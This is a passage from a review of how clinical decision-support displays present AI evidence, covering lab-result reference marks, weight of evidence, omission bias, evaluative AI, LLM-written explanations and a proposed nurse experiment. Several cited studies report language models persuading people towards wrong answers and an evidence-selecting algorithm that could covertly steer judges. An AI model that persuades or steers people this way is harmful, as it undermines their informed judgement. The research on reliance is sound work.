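A bigger limitation is that the researchers regarded the slightly abnormal results as not needing immediate action. Lower urgency was therefore always the right response, and the experiment could not show whether the mark would falsely reassure someone who did need help. A creatinine of 2.2 may be routine for a person with stable kidney disease but alarming in someone whose level was normal last week. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the danger level should vary with the patient and that clinicians may disagree about where to put it. Their wording, "many doctors", allows for this. *User-Centered System Design for Communicating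 Clinical Laboratory Test Results* describes a later interface that shortens the label to "Doctors are not concerned until here", which claims more agreement than there may be.

People also underestimate urgency, as Fraccaro and colleagues found with 20 kidney transplant patients. Each patient looked at nine sets of 28 test results and chose whether to call the doctor at once, arrange an appointment within four weeks or wait three months for the next one. Six of the nine sets called for action, but 13 of the 20 patients chose to wait on at least one of those six. Patients had the most trouble with the intermediate cases, in which two measures of kidney function were abnormal but potassium was normal.

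Some of these displays showed each value on a coloured bar against its standard range, and others grouped the results outside the range. According to a review of 39 studies, *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026), neither version significantly improved patients' interpretation. The study of these displays had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But marking results against standard ranges gives all 28 tests equal weight, so it cannot show that high potassium matters more to a transplant patient than most other abnormal results.

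Adding more references does not reliably help. The same review describes an experiment by Scherer and colleagues in which people understood results best, and judged their urgency more accurately, when a chart showed only a goal range rather than both a goal range and the standard range. This seems to conflict with the success of the danger mark, which was also a second reference. The difference may be that the mark adds to the standard range by showing how far outside it a value has to be before it matters, whereas a goal range and a standard range can classify the same value in opposite ways. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

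For the patient with lung disease, these findings support charting her saturation against her own usual level, with one mark at the point at which her doctors want to be called. Someone would have to set that point for her and revise it as her disease progresses. The experiments involved patients and members of the public, but nurses who read such values every day may respond less strongly to a line on a chart.

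## Showing evidence for one answer or for several

A display can use a sensible baseline and still mislead if it shows only the evidence for one answer. Suppose one in five patients who set off an alert has sepsis, and one such patient's record contains the four findings below. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding in patients with sepsis divided by its probability in patients without sepsis. The figures are invented.

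| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Probability of sepsis after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
| High temperature | 4 | +1.39 | 50% |
| High white cell count | 3 | +1.10 | 75% |
| Normal blood pressure | 1/3 | −1.10 | 50% |
| Normal lactate | 1/4 | −1.39 | 20% |

The last column comes from converting the probability to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The high temperature raises the odds to 1, and the white cell count raises them to 3, a probability of 75%. The other two findings bring the odds back to 0.25.

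A doctor who sees all four findings ends where she started, at 20%. If the display shows only the temperature and the white cell count, and she assumes there are no other findings, she reaches 75%. If it shows only the other two, she reaches 2%.

### Weight of evidence

The third column gives the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x* as:

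woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a reader can compare and add the weights as bars on a chart. Here the four weights add up to zero. If the display showed only the top two, an "all other findings" bar like the one in the lending example would show −2.48 and cancel them.

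The weight depends on which alternatives "not *h*" includes. A fever is strong evidence for influenza if the alternative is good health, but weak evidence if the alternative is pneumonia, which also causes fever. A display of weights should therefore show the alternatives, just as a display of attributions should show its baseline.

Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent, both among patients with sepsis and among patients without it. That is doubtful here, because a minor infection can raise both the temperature and the white cell count. In the extreme case, where every patient with a high temperature also has a high white cell count, the count would add no information. The two findings would then give 50% instead of 75%, and all four would give about 8%.

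Across the ward, an oxygen saturation of 90% might be four times as common in deteriorating patients as in stable ones, but among people with chronic lung disease it might be about equally common in both groups. For the patient with that disease, the diagnosis may be only weak evidence about deterioration by itself, but it makes her low saturation much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A chart of separately calculated weights would show a long bar for the saturation and a short one for the diagnosis, and their sum would be wrong.

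People make a similar mistake when they combine a program's advice with their own judgment. In an experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, although additional information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. If a radiologist's judgment and a program's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, they are not two separate pieces of evidence.

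### Whether readers allow for what is missing

Omission would do less harm if readers knew the selection rule and corrected for it. Suppose the doctor knows that the record has four findings and that the display shows every finding in favour of sepsis. She can infer that the two missing findings do not support it. If findings against sepsis typically have a likelihood ratio of 1/3, she can multiply the visible odds of 3 by 1/3 twice to get odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%, which is close to the correct 20%.

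The economist Paul Milgrom took this reasoning further in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). For example, sellers might have products that range in quality from 1 to 5, and be able to prove that quality or stay silent, but not lie about it. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by proving it. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller's product was between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove their quality too. This repeats until only sellers with a 1 stay silent. Sellers therefore gain nothing by hiding bad news when buyers are this sceptical.

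Real people are less sceptical than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin tested it in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. Participants tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and the guessers tended to guess too high when they were told nothing. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical. After an alert, a nurse rarely gets such feedback on what the display left out.

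Knowing how evidence was selected doesn't ensure that people account for what was left out. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated an average from a set of numbers. After their first estimate, the computer withheld numbers that contradicted it. Participants had been told this rule, but a substantial share still based their answers only on the numbers they could see. Further tests suggested that many of them never thought of the missing numbers, and that this happened more often when the problem was more complex.

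Decision-support displays make the correction even harder. Milgrom's buyers know that the seller has the information, but a doctor who sees no lactate result may not know whether the software left it out or nobody ordered the test. If the display has a fixed number of rows, the third finding might be missing only because there was no room for it. Enke did not test a line such as "2 findings against sepsis, not shown", but his results suggest that it would work better than a description of the rule in a manual, because it reminds the doctor of the missing evidence when she needs it.

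### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller, whose review of how people explain things appears earlier, argues for replacing the format in which a system recommends an answer and then justifies it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this format "recommend and defend" and warns that it may push people to accept the answer without question or reject it outright.

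Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The software may first help the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The user then picks a hypothesis, and the software gives the evidence for and against it. The user can also ask for a comparison, such as the evidence favoring influenza over pneumonia. The software need not recommend an answer, and the user decides which hypotheses to examine and when.

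The proposal rests on research into how people make decisions. According to this research, people quickly narrow their options to a few and then look for the advantages and disadvantages of each. A recommendation interrupts that process by starting with a conclusion. Miller intended his framework for fairly infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, not as a replacement for every alert.

Evaluative AI can show conflicts only within the information the model has, so the lung patient's diagnosis would be missing from both sides.

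### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the weights for the predicted price range, but wasn't shown the prediction or told which range the weights were for. A third could view the weights for all three ranges but saw no prediction.

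Participants divided 100 points among the three ranges according to how likely they thought each was. Le and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a participant's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower scores are better. For example, a person who is 80% sure gets 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one.

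| Average result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the two rates | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

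People who could see the evidence for every range had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, they agreed with far fewer wrong predictions and slightly fewer right ones. The difference between their rates of agreement with right and wrong predictions, calculated here from the published figures, shows that they were much better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They also took no longer.

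Hiding the prediction did not produce this result by itself. Participants who saw weights for an unnamed range agreed with wrong predictions about as rarely, but they also rejected many right ones. Le and colleagues suggest that these participants struggled to interpret the evidence without knowing which range it referred to, and relied instead on the facts about the house.

The Brier scores are poor in absolute terms. A participant who put 50% on the chosen answer every time would score 0.25, better than the average in any group. This is probably mainly because the model was wrong on six of the 12 houses chosen for the study. Le and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct, so their "decision accuracy" combines being right with being suitably confident.

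As in the stroke experiment with counterfactual explanations, the high share of wrong predictions favours the display that makes people more sceptical. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, participants who saw all the evidence accepted 20.6 points fewer of the wrong predictions and 6.6 points fewer of the right ones. If these rates stayed the same in normal use and every additional rejection of a wrong prediction led to the correct answer, showing all the evidence would produce more correct answers only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would produce about 4 fewer correct answers in every 100. In practice the break-even point would be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price range still has to choose between two others.

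In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three ranges mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. They also noticed when two ranges had similar support, a comparison that the group shown only one prediction could not make. For one house, a participant wrote that the evidence for low and medium was about equal and that both were viable.

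For another house, every weight favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in the group that saw all the evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing both sides could not help, because the weights were wrong.

Adding up weights can produce errors when there are more than two answers. For example, a market might have equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, with garages in 10% of low-priced, 50% of medium-priced and 90% of high-priced houses. New kitchens follow the same pattern, independently of garages within each range. Each feature alone has a weight of zero for medium, because half of medium-priced houses and half of all the others have it. But 25% of medium-priced houses have both features, compared with 41% of the others, so having both lowers the probability of a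 medium price from 33% to 23%, even though both bars are zero. Le and colleagues' model treats features as independent within each price range, but they are not necessarily independent when the other ranges are combined, so adding the bars gives only an approximate total.

### From houses to skin images

Photographs have no ready-made list of features such as house age. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that first finds visual concepts in an image and then calculates the weight of each concept for each hypothesis. Its demonstration uses images of skin lesions. According to the tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, the user selects one of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against it. The user does not have to view all seven. The user then gives a likelihood for each diagnosis.

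That freedom fits Miller's proposal, but it lets a user choose a one-sided view. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma and opens only the melanoma page will see the evidence against melanoma, but not how well another diagnosis explains the same lesion.

*Domain 2*, which describes the procedure for a study of the skin tool, lists seven concepts. Three are types of irregular pigmentation, and two of those have identical names. If they overlap in an image, adding their weights counts the same patch of skin more than once. Another concept is hair, which may carry a large weight but is medically irrelevant to the diagnosis. Le and colleagues suggest that users multiply each weight by how important they judge the concept to be, so a clinician would give hair an importance of zero. This works only if the concept's name on the display is clear enough for the clinician to recognise it.

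Participants in the study diagnose lesions with both interfaces, one with a recommendation and one without, then rate their preference and explain how they used the evidence. These interviews can show whether clinicians find the concepts medically sensible, which an experiment with house prices cannot.

### An independent test finds no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. The four people came from a set of 20 cases, and the model was right in 15 of them. Software divided the model's Shapley values into evidence for and against a high income and showed them as bars and text. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to press a button to see each side.

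| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.15). All three groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than the people with no assistance or only a recommendation. No group reported more mental effort.

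Kornowicz describes the evaluative AI group's engagement as superficial, although 63% opened both sides in every round. When they described their decisions, people without assistance mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Those with the AI may have relied on it for part of their reasoning, or they may have written about it instead of the characteristics.

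This result does not disprove the gain that Le and colleagues found. Kornowicz planned the sample to detect medium-sized differences, while the gain in Brier score in the house experiment was small. Each person also made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy. But the evaluative AI group had the worst average, even worse than the people with no help, so nothing in the experiment suggests that a larger sample would have shown a benefit.

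The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. One task had only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, and there was no third answer for a recommendation to obscure. The house task had three answers, and participants found it useful to compare them. Kornowicz's model was also right more often, so there was less to gain from making people question it. Designers can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered, and both experiments used members of the public rather than professionals.

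### Arguments for both answers

Language models can write a case for each answer instead of listing weights. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered once, then could question GPT-3.5, a language model from early 2023, before giving a final answer. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Before questioning it, half of them read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer.

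The model's own answer was right on three of each participant's four questions. People who had read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved from their first answer to their final one (p = 0.43), and neither group did better than the model's 75%.

The arguments made people more resistant to the model's answer. Based on the average shifts in log-odds, a person who began at 50% would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments and to about 83% without them. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but that comparison was exploratory. Their final Brier scores were significantly worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. The arguments therefore seem to have helped people catch errors but made their stated probabilities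 less accurate overall.

Recchia and colleagues found 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, participants had drawn out contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. People may therefore need a way to question the evidence on both sides as well as read it.

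Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for a single answer. More capable models persuaded judges more often, and the judges became less accurate. Experiments of this type assign the model the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good system would choose it, but they do show that the quality of a one-sided argument is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is true.

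### When one side is enough

Showing one answer with its supporting evidence saves time. In Kornowicz's experiment, displays that showed the evidence took about 15 seconds longer per case than a recommendation alone. The larger Brisbane hospital has about 410 alerts a day, so an extra 15 seconds on each would take about an hour and 40 minutes of staff time daily. Nurses judging real patients might need more or less time than the members of the public who guessed incomes in the experiment.

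A recommendation also helps when it is usually right. In Kornowicz's experiment, the group that saw only a recommendation had the best average score, slightly better than the model's own score of 0.178. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgment first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate. Withholding a good recommendation can therefore lead to worse decisions.

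A short one-sided display can be reasonable for a routine case. If a fraud-detection model flags a payment because the same stolen card was used five times that morning, an analyst gains little from a list of weak reasons why the payment might be genuine. The analyst can block the card and reverse the decision if the customer calls. A one-sided display is harder to justify when the decision is hard to reverse, or when the case is unlike those on which the model has a good record.

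A system can also change its format from case to case. Kornowicz describes work by Ma and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system still provided explanations but gave recommendations only where it was likely to be right. In an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people classified images more accurately when the software showed a set of the most likely answers. A ward system could show one diagnosis when the others are very improbable and compare two or three when their probabilities are close. It would still fail when its model is confident and wrong, as the model in Le and colleagues' experiment was on three of the 12 houses.

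### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space can be as misleading as leaving one out. Suppose another patient on the ward has three findings that support sepsis, with likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4, and three that count against it, with ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Together, these findings raise the probability of sepsis from 20% to about 97%. A display with three lines in each column makes the evidence look evenly divided, and a doctor who counts the lines may wait for another test when the patient needs treatment.

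Bars drawn to the same scale would show the imbalance, and so would verbal labels. Alvarez Melis and colleagues, whose method Le and colleagues adapted, sort weights into seven levels, from "decisive" evidence against a hypothesis to "decisive" evidence in its favour, with "not significant" in the middle. If all the opposing findings are "not significant", the display could replace their column with "No significant evidence against sepsis". It should not include weaker and weaker findings to fill the space.

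The risk is greater with written arguments, because a language model can produce a fluent case for almost any answer. A normal lactate result is evidence against sepsis because patients with sepsis are less likely to have one. But if the software always writes an argument for each answer, the existence of an argument is no evidence that its answer is right. Readers have to judge the argument by its content, and those without the relevant knowledge may not be able to.

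Designers can choose between the formats by calculating whether the omitted evidence would change the decision. Suppose doctors treat for sepsis when its probability is above 50%. For the patient with four findings, the probability is 75% given only the supporting evidence and 20% given all the evidence, so the display must include both sides. For the patient with six, the probabilities are 98% and 97%. Both are above 50%, so the three weak findings can stay behind a link.

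This test needs weights that are roughly correct and allow for findings that overlap. It also covers only evidence that the system has.

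## Charts, written explanations and access to the full record

After choosing the evidence, a designer must decide its form, its order, when it appears and how users reach the rest of the record. The four sepsis findings could appear as bars on a chart, as highlighted entries in the patient's notes or as a paragraph of text. Experiments seldom change one of these choices while keeping the evidence the same, so much of the usual advice about layout is based on argument rather than experimental results.

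### Charts, highlighting and prose

A chart makes sizes easy to compare, so bars suit weights of evidence and a line suits a patient's oxygen saturation over several months. But readers have to work out for themselves how the items relate. Highlighting shows each item alongside the surrounding sentences in the notes, but it needs a document to mark up. Prose can state how items relate, for example that a patient's saturation is low but has not changed since last month, although it can just as easily state a relation that does not exist.

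Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, showed 47 critical care doctors in Israel a simulated system that predicts bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). All three versions of the screen charted ten clinical measures over time and differed in the panel beside the charts, so the experiment could not show whether charts help. Doctors agreed with the predictions about equally often in all three versions, but reported lower trust when the screen showed the features behind the model's prediction (p = 0.05). With about 16 doctors per version and three patients each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in agreement.

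A direct comparison of highlighting and prose comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4, a language model, suggested an answer and was right on 80% of the tasks. Every participant worked with four versions of its advice, and these averages combine the two groups:

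| Average result | Suggestion only | Highlighting | Written reasons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Wrong suggestions that people followed | 71% | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| Seconds per task | 6 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, but highlighting did not. Neither changed accuracy significantly, partly because written reasons also led people to accept more right suggestions. Both kinds of explanation nearly doubled the time per task. Participants without suggestions were wrong on 53% of the tasks GPT-4 got wrong, so on those tasks the suggestion itself did more harm than the added reasons. Each participant saw only four wrong suggestions per version, and Chen and colleagues made sure the first five suggestions were right, which may have encouraged people to follow the later ones.

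### Does persuasive writing change decisions?

The best argument for written explanations is that people find them easier to understand. In work by Martens and colleagues, general users found written versions of SHAP explanations more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases. They usually understood the model's reasoning better too, but they did not agree with the model more often.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations improve decisions. They gave 320 people tables of facts and asked them to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the other three also read explanations that GPT-4o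 had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers expected more persuasive prose to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance rose, but only with the neutral explanations was it significantly higher than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). It seemed to taper off with the extreme style, perhaps because people found that style unconvincing.

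An exploratory analysis suggests that people who saw explanations followed more of both the right and the wrong predictions, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the full text had appeared.

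All participants could check the prose against the table of facts, so the experiment did not test prose that replaces the facts. The prose also came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same prompts. Judging by these texts, they did not expect very different results, but they did not test the new explanations on people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Asking for donations differs from explaining a prediction, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a current model's prose would have as little effect as GPT-4o's.

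### The order of items

Putting the most important item first means that people who stop reading early will still see it. But if the interface ranks items by their influence on the model, the first item may not be the one that exposes a mistake.

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several orders of presentation. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from a model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. For each of the seven or eight facts about a case, GPT-4 wrote a short note on how that fact might have led to the model's prediction. Because these notes were GPT-4's interpretations of the prediction, even a sensible one could misdescribe the model's actual reasoning.

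In the first experiment, 284 people saw no notes, all the notes at once, or one note at a time in random order. Neither way of showing the notes significantly changed accuracy or reliance. For the second experiment, Li and colleagues built an algorithm that decides which note to show next. It begins by choosing a target answer, which combines the model's prediction with a forecast of what the person would have answered alone. Such combinations are often more accurate than either the person or the model. Using data from earlier participants, the algorithm then estimates how each remaining note would change the person's chance of choosing the target. The immediate value of a note is:

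U = log [ P(target after the note) / P(target before the note) ]

The algorithm adds each note's own value to the expected value of later notes, shows the note with the highest total, and stops when no further note would help. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of choosing the target answer. A note about occupation would raise that chance to 50%, giving it a value of log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22, and a note about age would raise it to 44%, giving it a value of 0.10. Ignoring later notes, the algorithm shows the note about occupation. It then stops if every other note would lower the chance.

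This selection led to significantly better accuracy and less over-reliance on both tasks than ordering the notes randomly or by feature importance. It also used fewer notes, about three per income case instead of nearly five. The gain in accuracy persisted in a further experiment in which all groups saw about the same number of notes, so brevity alone does not explain it. The algorithm's advantage over simpler displays is less certain, since Li and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy over showing only the model's prediction for reoffending, or over showing all the notes for incomes.

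The notes that the algorithm selected were mostly one-sided. For income predictions, 64% of them supported the model's prediction when the target agreed with it, but only 11% did when the target differed. In effect, the algorithm starts with a target answer and selects notes that support it. This works if the target is right more often than the model, but it misleads people whenever the target is wrong. No group in the experiment saw only the target answer as a recommendation, which might have helped just as much with less reading.

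Li and colleagues warn that whoever sets the target can steer people's decisions. For example, someone could choose notes that push judges towards harsher treatment of a particular group. A lawyer who checked each note on the judge's screen might find nothing wrong, because the bias would lie in the choice of notes. Ordering by importance did worse in the experiment, but anyone with access to the scores can check whether a display has followed that rule.

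### Before or after the recommendation

People who see a recommendation first may read the evidence as support for it. Asking them for their own judgment first avoids this and leaves a record of what they thought without the software. But it takes longer, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. In the studies that Le and colleagues cite, radiologists who judged first used good advice less often.

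Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its own. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams switched from a right first answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

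Teams did much worse when one of the systems repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Two matching answers look like confirmation, but a team and a system can make the same mistake for the same reason. Every team answered before seeing the advice, so the tournaments cannot show whether answering first helped teams or made them more stubborn.

On a ward, the best time to show a message depends on what it says. A warning that a patient is getting worse should appear immediately, but a suggested diagnosis can often wait until the nurse has formed an opinion. The alert could show the vital signs at once and reveal "possible sepsis" only after the nurse has examined the patient and noted a first impression. This might help with colleagues fixating on sepsis, the problem the nurse educator in Brisbane described, but it could also delay treatment,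 so it would need testing with real patients.

### Quotations as a sign of quality

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team picked that answer.

The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both scored by a language model. Features that are easier to see predicted the teams' choices: whether the explanation contained quotations (70%), how similar its meaning was to other text in the task (66%) and how many words it shared with that text (63%). Only one feature, how firmly the explanation was based on evidence, was among the six best predictors of both right answers and the teams' choices.

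Quotations were sometimes a good guide. In one round, one system agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence. The other disagreed with 80% confidence, but cited the text of the question. One player trusted that citation more, and the team switched to the right answer. More generally, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. These are correlations, so the explanations with quotations may have been more convincing for other reasons.

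An accurate quotation can mislead by omitting the surrounding text. If a guideline states that "antibiotics are recommended if lactate is raised", an alert could quote only the first three words to support treating a patient whose lactate is normal. Showing the whole sentence in context lets the reader catch the omission, but the extra reading takes away some of the benefit of a short display.

### Leaving the rest of the record visible, a click away or out

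| The rest of the record | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can check the advice without looking for anything | It fills the screen, and users may overlook the fact that matters |
| One click away | The screen stays short and users can still check | Users who see no reason to doubt the advice may not click |
| Absent | The display is quick to read | Users cannot find the evidence against the advice |

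In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, many participants seem to have overlooked an unusual combination of rooms that was always on the screen, which shows the weakness of the first option. Results for the second option depend heavily on the setting.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI system to check eight factual claims. The system gave a verdict of true or false and a level of certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. All participants could open two short evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

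Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations made people less thorough. Among those without an explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% of those who read one kind of explanation and 57% of those who read the other. The documents may have mattered less once an explanation had summarised them. Participants used the right verdicts 73% of the time and the wrong ones 36% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

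Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge AI output. That is plausible, and participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. But every group had the documents, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without them. Participants could also choose to do more research without having to do it, whereas a fact-checker with a deadline would have to follow through. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the same experiment, so the two texts count as one result.

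In early trials of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, without a time limit. People often just read the evidence and ignored the AI. To get them to consider its advice, the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. If the evidence is short enough for users to settle a question by reading it, they may not need a recommendation.

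Far fewer people look at evidence on other sites. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked links to outside sources about 10% to 28% of the time, and only about 7% of the time for some health questions. Opening a document in the same window takes less effort than following a link to another site. The task also differed, because people checking claims expect to look at evidence.

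A small pilot is consistent with the low figures. Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, gave eight summer interns answers to eight health questions, with links to sources. They tried eight layouts, which varied the positions of the links and pictures and whether icons marked the links. Only three of the eight interns regularly followed the links, and the researchers detected no effect of layout on the interns' decisions.

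Those three interns each chose the best course of action in five of the eight scenarios, while the others managed two to four. This is weak evidence that following links improves decisions, because the sample is small and careful people may both check more and decide better. The three who checked were also the only ones who did not trust the answers. Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample, where people who trusted the system more used the evidence less (r = −0.29). Links are therefore least useful to people who already believe the advice, who are also most at risk if it is wrong.

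A designer can put useful information in the link itself. For the patient with lung disease, a button labelled "Chronic lung disease: usual saturation 90%" gives the nurse the fact she needs even if she never opens the record, while one labelled "More information" gives her no reason to press it. A person or software still has to recognise which fact belongs on the label.

Users cannot check evidence that the interface leaves out entirely, and the earlier experiment with hidden features suggests that an explanation does not make up for its absence. Leaving out a fact is safe only if it would not change the decision or the user is certain to see it elsewhere.

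### Summaries without a stated selection rule

A top-three display can add up the scores of the items it hides, but a language model that summarises a patient's record does not score the items it leaves out. It builds the text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation given the record, the instructions and the text so far. If a diagnosis is missing, there is no cut-off that someone could inspect or move. When asked why it left the diagnosis out, the model gives a plausible reason, but not a record of how the omission happened.

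The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment were selections of this kind. GPT-4o received 12 facts about each student and an instruction to explain its prediction, but no rule about which facts to mention. Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having GPT-4 write a note on every fact and leaving the selection to a separate algorithm whose formula others can examine.

Without scores, the only way to measure omissions is to compare the summary with its source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare transcripts of consultations with the notes a language model wrote from them. The clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45% across the transcript sentences, and false or unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. They classed about one in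 six omissions as major.

At a rate of 3.45%, a consultation of 100 sentences would have three or four omissions, or about one major omission for every two notes. The rate is an average over 18 combinations of prompts and methods, and the researchers reduced the number of major errors as they improved these. It covers only single consultations. A summary of ten years of records has to leave out nearly everything, so the hard part is deciding which omissions count as errors.

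Many tools link each sentence of a summary to its source. This lets a reader check what the summary includes, but a diagnosis that the summary omits has no link. Ordinary software can copy facts that should never go missing, such as diagnoses, allergies and current drugs, from the record into a fixed panel beside the summary. The nurse would then see the chronic lung disease even if the risk model had ignored it and the summary had left it out, provided someone had entered it in the record.

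## Testing how users respond

Only an experiment can show whether nurses read a fixed panel of diagnoses and make better decisions with it, however sensible the safeguard looks. Many of the experiments described so far lacked a comparison needed to judge a selection of evidence. For example, the stroke study with seven therapists had no reference answer, and the fact-checking experiment had no group without access to the evidence documents. A good test has to separate the effect of the advice from the effects of showing some evidence, choosing it well and leaving the rest out.

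### Five conditions

Suppose nurses review 40 past cases and decide for each whether to call a doctor. They first see a short summary with the reason for admission and the latest vital signs, and give an answer. The screen then changes and they answer again.

| Condition | What the screen adds | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | How much people improve by looking again |
| Advice alone | The system's answer | The effect of advice, compared with no AI |
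| Advice with selected evidence | The answer and three chosen items | The effect of evidence, compared with advice alone |
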